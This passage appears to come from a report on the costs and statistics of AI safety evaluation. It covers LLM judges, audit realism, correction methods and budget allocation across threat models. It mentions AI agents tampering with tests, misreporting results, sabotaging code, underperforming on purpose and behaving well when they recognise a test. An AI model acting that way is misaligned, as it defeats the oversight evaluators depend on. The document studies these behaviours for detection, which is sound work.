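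OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%, so the automatic grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement above chance that a second expert would. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

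Epoch AI has run a smaller test on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt per task. The best two met 65% of the standards on which Epoch would judge a person's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

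Testing six models once on each of 11 tasks produces only 66 results. If each result took 109 minutes to grade, as in GDPval, one grader would need about 120 hours. Grading ten attempts per model at each task, to measure how reliable the models are, would take 1,200 hours.

One of the October failures shows why the grader has to understand the work. GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. A grader who checked only that the report contained a clear finding might have given it credit.

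### Choosing which transcripts to read

A finished result may not show how the model produced it. An agent that fixes a bug and one that tampers with the test can both report success, and a reviewer has to read the transcript to tell them apart. Nobody can read every transcript in a large set of tests, so evaluators usually pass them through several stages:

1. A judge model scores every transcript.
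2. A stronger judge rereads the high-scoring ones and quotes the passages that caused concern.
3. A reviewer reads those passages in context and decides whether the failure is real.
4. Someone who knows the environment settles doubtful cases, such as an agent that broke a rule because a tool was faulty.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of transcripts, including ones that the judge did not flag. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), automatic tests checked whether the agents' code worked, and researchers then examined one randomly chosen run per task by hand. The hours of manual review therefore grow with the number of tasks, not the number of runs. This method suits judging ordinary quality, but if one run in 100 contains sabotage, a single random pick has only a 1% chance of selecting that run.

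Suppose an evaluator has 20,000 transcripts, a judge flags 2% of them, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each. Then

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 hours = 100 hours,

which costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. If the transcripts are longer and take an hour each, the bill rises to $60,000.

The number of flags depends mostly on false alarms, because real failures are rare. Suppose 20 of the transcripts contain a real failure and the judge catches 18 of them. The table shows the effect of the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless transcripts that the judge flags.

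| False-alarm rate | Transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real | Hours at 15 minutes each | Hours at 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 118 | 15% | 30 | 118 |
| 1.9% | 400 | 4.5% | 100 | 400 |
| 5% | 1,017 | 1.8% | 254 | 1,017 |

Even in the middle row, a reviewer reads 21 false alarms for every real failure. This ratio is realistic for well-behaved models, since every flagged run that AISI's researchers read in their sabotage study was a false alarm. Tired reviewers may start to dismiss real failures.

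A second judge can reduce the number of transcripts the evaluator has to read. If it clears three-quarters of the false alarms in the middle row and wrongly clears a tenth of the real failures, about 112 transcripts remain, which take 28 hours to read. The evaluator saves 72 hours but probably misses two of the 18 real failures.

### Checking the judge against people

To trust these numbers, an evaluator has to know how often the judge is wrong. Evaluators usually check this by having people label a set of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, then comparing the labels with the verdicts. Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. In the example above, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with perfect human labels on 99.9% of transcripts. Evaluators need to measure separately how many real failures the judge catches and how many harmless transcripts it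 flags.

Measuring the catch rate, the share of failures that are caught, requires examples of real failures. With 100 examples, an evaluator can estimate a catch rate of 90% to within about six percentage points. But if one transcript in 1,000 contains a failure, finding 100 by reading at random would take about 100,000 transcripts and 25,000 hours. Evaluators can get examples much more cheaply by recording models that researchers have instructed or trained to misbehave, as Anthropic did when it tried its audit on three models known to engage in sabotage, though staged failures may be easier to spot than natural ones.

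The evaluator also needs to know what the judge missed in this set of tests. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 19,600 unflagged transcripts, which takes 75 hours, and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one, or 196 missed failures compared with 18 caught. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or about 20 missed failures, would mean reading about 3,000 transcripts, which takes 750 hours. Reviewers would probably find misses sooner by choosing transcripts that scored just below the threshold, but they would then need to reweight the sample to estimate the overall rate.

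Human labels contain mistakes too. If reviewers disagree as often as GDPval's experts did, each transcript needs at least two readers and someone to settle their differences, which more than doubles the hours of review.

### What LLM judges save

Judges save a great deal of reading in large sets of tests. Reading all 20,000 transcripts would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000. With a judge, the evaluator needs 100 hours for the flagged transcripts, 75 for the sample of unflagged ones and 25 for 100 known failures, which comes to 200 hours, or $30,000. Half of that time is spent on validation. With the stricter check for missed failures, the total rises to 875 hours, 89% of it for validation. These totals exclude the model calls for judging realism and the staff who supervise live tests.

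The saving was even larger in Anthropic's search for cyber incidents, where one person would have needed about 18 years to read the 141,006 runs at 15 minutes each. However, the reviewing model missed one of the incidents.

Experts can also write grading guidance for a model to reuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes studies of how much AI helps people as the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but slow and expensive to run. AISI therefore designed long written tasks for which experts write the guidance and a model can apply it to every answer. Expert hours grow with the number of tasks instead of the number of runs.

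Other evidence suggests that evaluators can rely on this saving least where they need it most. In a report comparing five methods of grading with language models, RAND, a US research organisation, says that existing language-model judges are biased and depart from expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. GDPval's automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when grading capable OpenAI models, probably because models tend to favour their own output. An evaluator who validated a judge on last year's models could therefore overestimate how well it grades this year's. Validation is better treated as a recurring cost, with a repeat whenever the judge, the tasks or the model under test changes substantially.

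Whether an automated judge is worth validating depends on the number of tests. If there are 200 transcripts and each takes an hour to read, reading them all takes 200 hours, while reading a validation sample of 300 such transcripts would take 300. Evaluators with a small set of long, realistic runs should therefore read them all.

Automated tests can sometimes grade long runs without a judge. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, asks agents to recreate 25 existing programs and runs hidden tests on the results. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that a single task cost $2,600 to run. The hidden tests can show whether the new program behaves like the original, but checking whether the agent broke any rules would mean searching 19 days of transcript.

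Automatic grading also affects which tasks evaluators choose. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. The same bias would weaken safety tests, because a program can detect a deleted file much more easily than a misleading summary written for a manager.

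## Whether fewer realistic tests beat many cheap ones

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between kinds of test, some of which cost several thousand times as much as others. The table compares the seven cases. Costs marked with an asterisk are based on assumed prices. The realism column uses several different measures, so its figures can't be compared across rows.

| Case | Build cost | Cost per test | Human work | Realism | Coverage |
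|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts and public benchmarks | Unpublished for prompts; many benchmarks are free to reuse | Up to $0.025 for a synthetic item, $1.84 for an average agent run | Checking items and graders | Low: GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of traditional tests | Very wide for short tasks |
| Simulated audits | Unpublished; mainly time spent writing seeds | $0.93 ordinary, $19.20 refined | Reading flagged transcripts | Win rate 10% ordinary, 26% refined | Anything an auditor can describe in text |
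| Coding agents in real software | Unpublished; the tools are free | About $2 for a short audit | As for simulated audits | Win rate 21%, compared with 9% outside the product | Coding work only |
| Replicas | $20,000 to $300,000, plus $200 to $2,000 per task | About $4 | Engineers and people who know the trade | No published win rate | One site or firm, a few hundred tasks |
| Cyber ranges and live internet | Unpublished | $30 to $100 in tokens* | Supervision, security and clean-up | Real systems, which models often took for simulations | Narrow: 122 runs on two challenges |
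| Production replay | Unpublished | $0.22 for a chat reply* | Privacy work, upkeep of graders | 5.12% classified as tests, compared with 5.38% of real chats | Very wide, but few rare events |
| Human baselines and expert grading | About $79,000 for 220 office tasks | $86 per graded comparison | Nearly the whole cost | Tasks from real jobs; no win rate | Narrow: 220 tasks |

The audit prices and win rates are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and come from Ahlqvist and colleagues. The replay percentages come from Williams and colleagues.

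Realistic tests aren't always expensive. Replaying real chats is very realistic and probably cheap, so a developer measuring how often ordinary failures occur has little reason to use anything else. The choice between a few realistic tests and many cheap ones matters mainly to evaluators without access to real traffic and to anyone studying situations too rare to appear in it.

### Bias and sampling error

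Suppose that *n* independent tests produce misbehaviour at a rate *q*, which may differ from the rate in real use. The expected squared error of the measured rate is

mean squared error = bias² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*,

where the bias is the gap between *q* and the real rate. The second term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluator runs more tests. The bias stays the same however many tests there are. The square root of the total gives a typical error in percentage points.

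The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In both, realistic tests show four-fifths of the real rate. Cheap tests show a fifth, because models recognise many of them and behave well.

| Real rate | Tests | Rate under test | Bias (points) | Sampling error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 cheap | 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 1,000 realistic | 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
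| 0.01% | 20,000 cheap | 0.002% | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 realistic | 0.008% | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

At a real rate of 1%, the realistic tests are clearly better. After about 30 cheap tests, bias makes up most of the error, and the remaining 19,970 hardly improve the result. About 130 realistic tests would be as accurate as any number of cheap ones.

When the true failure rate is 0.01%, the cheap tests have the smaller error, but neither set is much use for estimating the rate. The cheap set has a 67% chance of producing no failures, and the realistic set has a 92% chance. An evaluator who ran no tests and reported zero would be off by 0.01 percentage points, slightly more than the cheap set's error and less than the realistic set's.

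For failures this rare, an evaluator can at best hope for a useful upper limit on the failure rate. If neither set shows a failure, the rule of three gives limits of 0.015% for the cheap tests and 0.3% for the realistic ones. If the evaluator knew that the cheap tests showed one-fifth of the real rate and the realistic tests four-fifths, the limits for real use would be 0.075% and 0.375%, so the cheap tests would still give the lower limit. But nobody knows these fractions for rare failures. If the cheap tests show only a hundredth of the real rate, their limit rises to 1.5%.

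### What $20,000 buys in audits

At $0.93 each, $20,000 buys about 21,500 ordinary audits. At $19.20, it buys about 1,040 audits with critique refinement. Suppose that a test is informative only if the model fails to recognise it. Then

informative tests = budget / price × share unrecognised,

and refinement pays only if it raises the unrecognised share about 21-fold. If models miss 1% of ordinary audits, the evaluator gets 215 informative ones, and refined audits match that only if models miss about 21% of them. If models miss 5% of ordinary audits, refinement can't win, because it would need a share above 100%. But if models recognise every ordinary audit, a single refined audit that passes for real is worth more than all 21,500.

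A realism win rate of 10% doesn't mean that models fail to recognize 10% of audits as tests, because even a test that nobody could tell from real use would score only about 50%.

The available measures show increases far smaller than 21-fold. In an earlier version of the refinement method, Sonnet 4.6's win rate roughly tripled, and its average score for voiced awareness fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those scores are read loosely as shares of audits, the unrecognised share rose from 87% to 98%, or 1.1-fold. The true increase could still be 21-fold if models recognise nearly all ordinary audits without saying so, which these measures can't rule out.

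Two things make the comparison more favourable to refinement. First, grading and human review cost money for both kinds of audit. If they add $5 per audit, the prices become $5.93 and $24.20, and refinement has to raise the unrecognised share only fourfold. Second, 21,500 audits would run each of the 181 seeds in Petri's second release about 119 times, so the audits would be far from independent.

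Tests that a model recognises can still be useful, since current models seldom appear to game their audits. The error formula allows for this. If, as before, ordinary audits show one-fifth of the real failure rate and refined audits show four-fifths, ordinary audits have the smaller error up to a budget of about $2,500 when the real rate is 1%, and up to about $250,000 when it is 0.01%. In both cases, refined audits have the smaller error once the evaluator can afford enough of them to expect about one failure. On a smaller budget, the cheaper ordinary audits are usually the better choice.

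### Searching cheaply and confirming realistically

An evaluator can also use cheap tests to find suspicious scenarios, then check those scenarios with realistic tests. Suppose $9,300 buys 10,000 ordinary audits, each of a different scenario, and a judge flags 100 of them. Running three refined audits of each flagged scenario costs $5,760. The refined audits should be new runs, because some of the original flags will have come from luck or a clumsy auditor.

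This design keeps the wide coverage of cheap tests and removes many false alarms. But it misses failures in scenarios where the model recognised the cheap audit and behaved well, so the evaluator should also run refined audits of some scenarios that passed. The remaining $4,940 pays for 257 of these audits, on scenarios chosen at random. If none shows a failure, up to about 1.2% of the 9,900 unflagged scenarios could still produce one in a realistic version. That is about 115 scenarios, which is more than the search flagged.

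The flagged cases also don't give a failure rate, because the evaluator searched for them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, and that failures do not carry over reliably from one search method to another.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' untested idea of refining only an audit's crucial turns could also save money. A 30-turn audit with three refined turns would need 150 model calls, compared with 60 for an ordinary audit and 960 for a fully refined one. If cost were proportional to the number of calls, this audit would cost about $2.80, though later turns cost more because the transcript is longer. At $2.80, the unrecognised share would have to rise only about threefold to justify the extra cost.

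If only some turns are refined, they would probably be the opening, which sets the scene, and the one that presents the temptation. But a single odd tool result on an unrefined turn may be enough to reveal the test to the model, and the auditor cannot undo that later.

### Correcting many cheap results with a few costly ones

If an evaluator runs the same scenarios in both a cheap and a realistic version, the differences show how far off the cheap results are. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, uses those differences to correct a much larger set of cheap results. In the notation used here, the estimate is

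λ × (average of *N* cheap results) + average over *n* pairs of (realistic result − λ × cheap result).

Each result is 1 if the model misbehaved and 0 if it didn't. The *N* scenarios run only in the cheap version, and the *n* others run in both the cheap and realistic versions. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the cheap results.

For example, a model might cheat in 20% of 5,000 cheap tests. In 500 paired scenarios, it might cheat in 22% of the cheap versions and 31% of the realistic ones. With λ = 1, the correction is the 9-point difference, so the estimated cheating rate in realistic tests is 29%.

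The method assumes that the evaluator draws the paired scenarios at random from the same population as the other scenarios. The cheap tests don't need to be accurate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even when the cheap measure is biased. But the method estimates the average result of the realistic tests, so if those show 0.8% where real use would show 1%, the corrected figure will also average 0.8%.

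Pooling the two kinds of result would not remove the bias. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated robot and an imperfect copy with altered gravity. When data from the original were scarce, pooling them with a large share of data from the copy reduced the error. As more data from the original accumulated, the pooled error levelled off above the error from the original data alone, while the corrected estimate kept improving.

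The gain depends on how closely the paired results agree. With the best λ and unlimited cheap tests, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − ρ²) × variance of the realistic results / *n*,

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and realistic results. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore save at most about half the realistic tests, and a correlation of 0.3 would save 9%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that, in large samples, a well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as the costly results alone, even if the cheap measure is useless. The evaluator would still have paid for the cheap tests, though.

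Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, take the prices into account. They consider a cheap rating for every item and a costly one for a random share, with λ fixed at 1. The best share is

√[(*c*/*C*) × *D*/(*V* − *D*)],

where *c* and *C* are the cheap and costly prices, *V* is the variance of the costly results, and *D* is the average squared difference between the two. For yes-or-no results, *D* is just the share of items on which they disagree. If *D* is at least *V* × *C*/(*C* + *c*), the cheap results don't help, and the evaluator should pay for costly ones throughout.

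Applied to audits at $0.93 and $19.20, the formula gives very different answers for common and rare behaviour:

| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in realistic tests | 30% | 0.8% |
| Share of scenarios where the versions disagree | 10% | 0.6% |
| Best share to run in both versions | 21% | 39% |
| Saving compared with realistic tests alone | 28% | 4% |

For the common behaviour, $20,000 would pay for about 4,030 scenarios, 850 of them in both cheap and realistic versions. The typical error would be 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 points if all the money went to realistic tests. For the rare behaviour, the calculation assumes that the rate in cheap tests is 0.2% and that every failure they find also occurs in the realistic version. Even then, combining the two kinds of test saves almost nothing, because the cheap tests miss three-quarters of the failures.

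Angelopoulos and colleagues obtained a much larger saving when they tried their method on language models. They estimated how often evaluators would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. A small model gave the cheap ratings, and each expensive rating was the majority verdict from ten evaluations by a larger model. The method that chose which items to send to the larger model needed about 40% of the usual budget for the same error. The researchers had tuned it on comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they tuned it on the first 200 items instead.

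An evaluator shouldn't expect to save that much by mixing test environments. Both raters in that trial read the same answers, but a cheap audit and a realistic one produce different conversations, and the model may act differently in each by chance. No published trial seems to have used realistic test environments to correct the results of cheap ones for a language model.

The closest evidence comes from robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up objects and put them down, both in the laboratory and in simulation. Combining 60 paired trials with up to 700 extra simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and by over 20% in a second experiment where it was 0.59. These reductions are about half the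 theoretical maximum, probably because the method fixed λ at 1 and used cautious intervals that hold for small samples. More simulation would have helped little, since the gains in the second experiment had levelled off by about 500 extra runs.

### When cheap and costly results stop agreeing

In the robot study, when the researchers dropped one difficult starting position and kept three easy ones, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. The simulations reflected the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but didn't predict the small differences among the easy ones. Safety tests could have the same problem. Cheap audits may correctly show that a model misbehaves more under pressure than during routine work, but not help predict which of 50 similar high-pressure scenarios will make it misbehave.

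Correlation also disappears if the model recognises every cheap test and behaves perfectly in it. The cheap tests then all show zero misbehaviour, whatever the model does in the realistic versions, so only the realistic tests are informative.

The correction sometimes changes direction between models. Critique refinement raised the scores for concerning behaviour on three models but lowered them on GPT-5.5, so a correction measured on one model could make the estimate for another worse. Tuning the method on other models, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did for their graders, would therefore be risky here, and evaluators should collect new pairs for every model.

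The direction of the error can also differ between tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries in tests of customer-service agents. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted success rates by up to 9 points. The simulated users were an especially poor substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single average correction could hide these differences, so an evaluator should group the scenarios and estimate a separate correction, with its own λ, for each group.

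Paired tests are least informative about very rare failures. Suppose that 20,000 cheap tests and 1,000 paired realistic ones find no failures. The estimated correction is zero, but by the rule of three, the failure rate in realistic tests could still be as high as 0.3%. The 20,000 cheap tests lower that limit only if the evaluator assumes that the failure would have appeared in them too.

A pilot can show whether the method is worth using. According to Badithela and colleagues, it is worth using only if the differences within pairs vary less than the realistic results do on their own. At the audit prices above, a pilot of 200 pairs would cost about $4,000, a fifth of a $20,000 budget, but its realistic results would also count towards the final estimate.

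### Oversampling the dangerous cases

An evaluator can oversample the cases most likely to go wrong and then reweight the results, as Williams and colleagues propose for production replay. Suppose that one session in 1,000 gives an agent the chance to delete a customer's data. The evaluator replays 10,000 of those sessions and 10,000 others, and finds 20 failures in the first group and none in the second. The estimated overall rate is

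0.001 × 0.2% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.0002%,

or one session in 500,000. A random sample of 20,000 sessions would almost certainly have contained no failures. But the second group could still have a failure rate of up to 0.03%, which is 150 times the estimate. The design measures the danger that the evaluator had thought of much better than the total danger.

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to a model's answers. The evaluator draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then gives each one a weight that corrects for the alteration:

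estimated rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model / probability under the altered model].

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method assumes that the altered model can give every answer the original can. It also needs a reliable judge of harm.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. They altered each model by adding a vector to its internal activity that pushed it towards harmful answers. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first part of an answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to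 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have had only a 5% chance of including any failures.

The trial also shows that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that lead to harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

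Other researchers are refining the technique. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also reweights answers from a less safe model, and notes that the search may reveal concrete ways for the original model to fail. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no second model. They generate answers in stages and take more samples from openings that seem likelier to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity.

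All three methods reduce sampling error but not bias. They estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, so if the prompt looks like a test, the estimate still describes how the model behaves in a test. The evaluator also needs many prompts, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Long agent runs would probably be harder to evaluate than short answers, because each run's weight is a product of probabilities over every token, so a handful of runs could dominate the average.

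These methods require access to a model's probabilities or internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models. A developer has both that access and real conversations to use as prompts. It could replay conversations from the riskiest groups and use importance sampling to estimate how often the new model would fail in each. That would reduce both terms of the error, at least for chat, but nobody has reported trying it.

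## Dividing a test budget among threat models

The methods described so far estimate one failure rate at a time. Most evaluators have to test for several threats on a single budget, and a test that suits one threat may be nearly useless for another.

### What each threat requires of a test

| Threat | What realism must achieve | Most suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday misbehaviour towards users | The same mix of requests as in real use | Production replay |
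| Help with misuse | A user who persists and adapts as a real one would | Simulated conversations of many turns, with experts checking the grades |
| Dangerous capabilities | The tools, time and tokens a real attacker would have | A few long runs in an isolated range |
| Sabotage by internal coding agents | The developer's own software, code and jobs | Replayed internal sessions and audits inside the real product |
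| Rare deliberate misconduct at high stakes | A temptation that the model takes for real | Recorded work with a temptation added, backed by safeguards other than tests |

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do, while tests for the other threat models measure what it chooses to do. In a capability test, the evaluator wants the model to try its hardest, which it can do even if it knows it is being tested. Realism therefore mostly means adequate tools and a large enough budget for each run. One success proves the model has the capability, so a few long runs can be worth more than thousands of short ones. The price of a run should include a share of the expected cost of accidents, including the cost of investigations like the search of 481 million transcripts that followed the incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*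 (2026).

A low score is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have failed to draw out everything the model can do. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi describes an Anthropic test where this problem undermined the company's confidence in the result. A model might also underperform on purpose. To look for this, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The company thought a model was unlikely to hold back without mentioning it in its reasoning, but thezvi doubts that this will remain true. Even if all 1,000 transcripts were clean, the rule of three would only show that the rate of deliberate underperformance that a model mentions is below 0.3%.

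Capability results also affect how much to spend on the other tests. If a model can't carry out an attack, the evaluator has less reason to pay for a realistic test of whether it would.

For everyday misbehaviour, production replay gets the mix of requests right almost automatically. Williams and colleagues point out that coverage then depends on sample size and on how well the audit detects misbehaviour in the sample. They set their own audit's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000, so rarer failures still need other tests.

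Help with misuse often emerges over several messages. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives an example from Anthropic's research: a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, so Anthropic has a second model play the user and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. Anthropic also wants evaluators to count refusals of legitimate requests, because a model that refused every question about self-harm would score well on a test of refusals but fail people who need help. A warning may lead an LLM judge to pass a harmful answer, so experts have to check the grades.

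Suspicion of a test may distort misuse results less than others, because a model may be just as suspicious of a scammer's real questions.

Developers have a large advantage over outsiders in testing coding agents for sabotage. In a post on the limits of testing, Vojta writes that an academic who wanted to know whether a model would sabotage AI research would have to invent an AI company, while a developer already has the data and the jobs. Vojta recommends that people test models on work they really do. The academic could, for example, test whether a model gives sabotaged advice on a grant proposal for safety research. Even this takes some staging. If the test runs after the proposal is submitted, the deadline has passed, and someone has to remove the confirmation emails and other traces.

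No existing test is very well suited to rare, deliberate misconduct at high stakes. The best option is probably to add a temptation to recorded work, as Ivanov's LURE method does, although it is difficult to make the temptation fit the rest of the record.

### The allocation rule

Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing a sample among groups, called *Neyman allocation*, and it applies to threats as well. For each threat, let

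- *w* be its weight, meaning how much an error of one percentage point in its failure rate matters
- σ be the standard deviation of a single result
- *c* be the cost of one test
- *n* be the number of tests.

The evaluator wants to make the sum of *w*²σ²/*n* over all threats as small as possible without exceeding the budget. One more dollar buys 1/*c* tests of a threat and reduces its term by about *w*²σ²/(*cn*²). If that reduction were larger for one threat than for another, moving a dollar between them would help, so at the best division the reductions are equal. Solving for *n* gives

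tests per threat ∝ *w*σ / √*c*.

Multiplying by *c* gives the money for each threat, which is proportional to *w*σ√*c*. A more expensive test therefore gets more money but fewer runs.

Suppose that sabotage has a weight of 10, a deviation of 0.1 and a cost of $20 per test, while misuse has a weight of 1, a deviation of 0.3 and a cost of $1. For yes-or-no results, σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so these deviations correspond to failure rates of about 1% and 10%. Then

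- sabotage: 10 × 0.1 × √20 = 4.47
- misuse: 1 × 0.3 × √1 = 0.30.

Sabotage tests receive 4.47/4.77, or about 94%, of the money. A budget of $20,000 pays for 937 sabotage tests and 1,257 misuse tests. Splitting the money equally would make the combined weighted error about a third larger.

The weights are the least certain numbers in this calculation, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Weight of sabotage (misuse = 1) | Share of money for sabotage | Sabotage tests | Misuse tests |
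|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 599 | 8,030 |
| 3 | 82% | 817 | 3,655 |
| 10 | 94% | 937 | 1,257 |
| 100 | 99% | 993 | 133 |

Raising the weight on sabotage from 1 to 100 adds fewer than 400 sabotage tests and removes almost 7,900 misuse tests. Sabotage tests are so expensive that the last few percent of the budget pays for few of them, but it would pay for a good set of misuse tests. Setting the weight too high is therefore worse than setting it too low. Using 10 when the right weight is 1 makes the combined error 72% larger than necessary, compared with 22% for using 1 when the right weight is 10.

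Evaluators can't derive the weights from statistics alone. A natural choice is the harm from one failure multiplied by the number of opportunities for it in real use, but people could easily disagree about catastrophic harm by a factor of a thousand. An evaluator can limit the effect of a badly chosen weight by reserving a minimum number of tests for every threat before applying the rule. In this example, 300 misuse tests would cost only $300 and would measure a 10% failure rate to within about 3.4 percentage points.

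The deviations are guesses too, and the rule assigns less money to a threat when its failures are rarer, even if they are just as severe. If sabotage occurs in 0.01% of tests instead of 1%, its deviation falls to 0.01 and its share of the budget falls from 94% to 60%. If a pilot found no failures, the estimated deviation would be zero and sabotage tests would get no money at all. The evaluator should instead calculate the deviation from the pilot's upper limit on the failure rate. After 100 tests without a failure, that limit is 3%, which gives a deviation of 0.17.

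When no failures are likely, it makes more sense to minimise the weighted upper limits, which are 3*w*/*n* for each threat. The same reasoning then gives

tests per threat ∝ √(*w*/*c*),

which needs no deviation. In the example sabotage receives 93% of the money, almost the same as before. The weights matter less here, and equal weights would still give sabotage 82%.

Neither version accounts for build costs, which the evaluator has to subtract from the budget before dividing it. A small share of a small budget won't cover a $300,000 replica, so the evaluator has to decide whether to test for a threat with one at all.

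Both versions also assume that the tests are unbiased, which evaluators often can't establish for sabotage. In the example, 937 tests would measure a failure rate of 1% with a sampling error of about 0.33 percentage points. If models recognised many of the tests and failed at only a fifth of their real rate, the real rate would be 5% and the estimate would be 4 points too low. Most of the 94% would have gone to reducing sampling error, which doesn't correct this bias. The evaluator would do better to buy fewer but more realistic sabotage tests, or to pair some of the tests with realistic versions.

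The bias may also differ between models. According to cheema, awareness of being tested affected a choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, compared with 43% for Mythos 5.2.

### How developers and institutes divide their effort

No developer seems to publish how it divides its testing budget among threats. What they do publish gives only indirect evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment relies only partly on tests of the models' choices. The report devotes about nine pages to showing that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, six to evidence from its alignment assessment about severe hidden misalignment, and ten to safeguards that would limit the harm from misalignment that is known or appears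 only in certain contexts. These page counts are a poor guide to spending.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's outside view of the report in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If limited capabilities are the main reassurance, that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, and developers will have to spend more on finding out what their models tend to do.

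METR examined some threats in more depth than others. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was part of a much larger investigation. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and that METR also interviewed employees. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

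How an institute divides its effort depends partly on what companies let it see, so the difference in depth does not show that METR considers automated research the greater danger. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work before Anthropic announced new terms of access for independent evaluators.

Earlier in the year, METR had focused on one threat across several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period was one month.

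According to Chan and Huamani, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and tokens. Its scarcest resource is probably staff time, so the allocation rule should use hours of work instead of dollars. A test that uses many free tokens but needs only ten minutes of reading would then take up little of the budget.

Developers usually pair broad automated testing with narrower expert work. Business Standard reports that OpenAI combines scalable automated tests with deeper assessments by experts. Google DeepMind adds manual red-teaming, in which specialists try to get round a model's safeguards. The article gives no budgets for either company.

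Secrecy about spending is part of a wider lack of public evidence about AI risk. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. An easy first step would be to publish the number of tests for each threat, their cost and the hours people spent on them. These figures would reveal little that helps a model recognise the tests.

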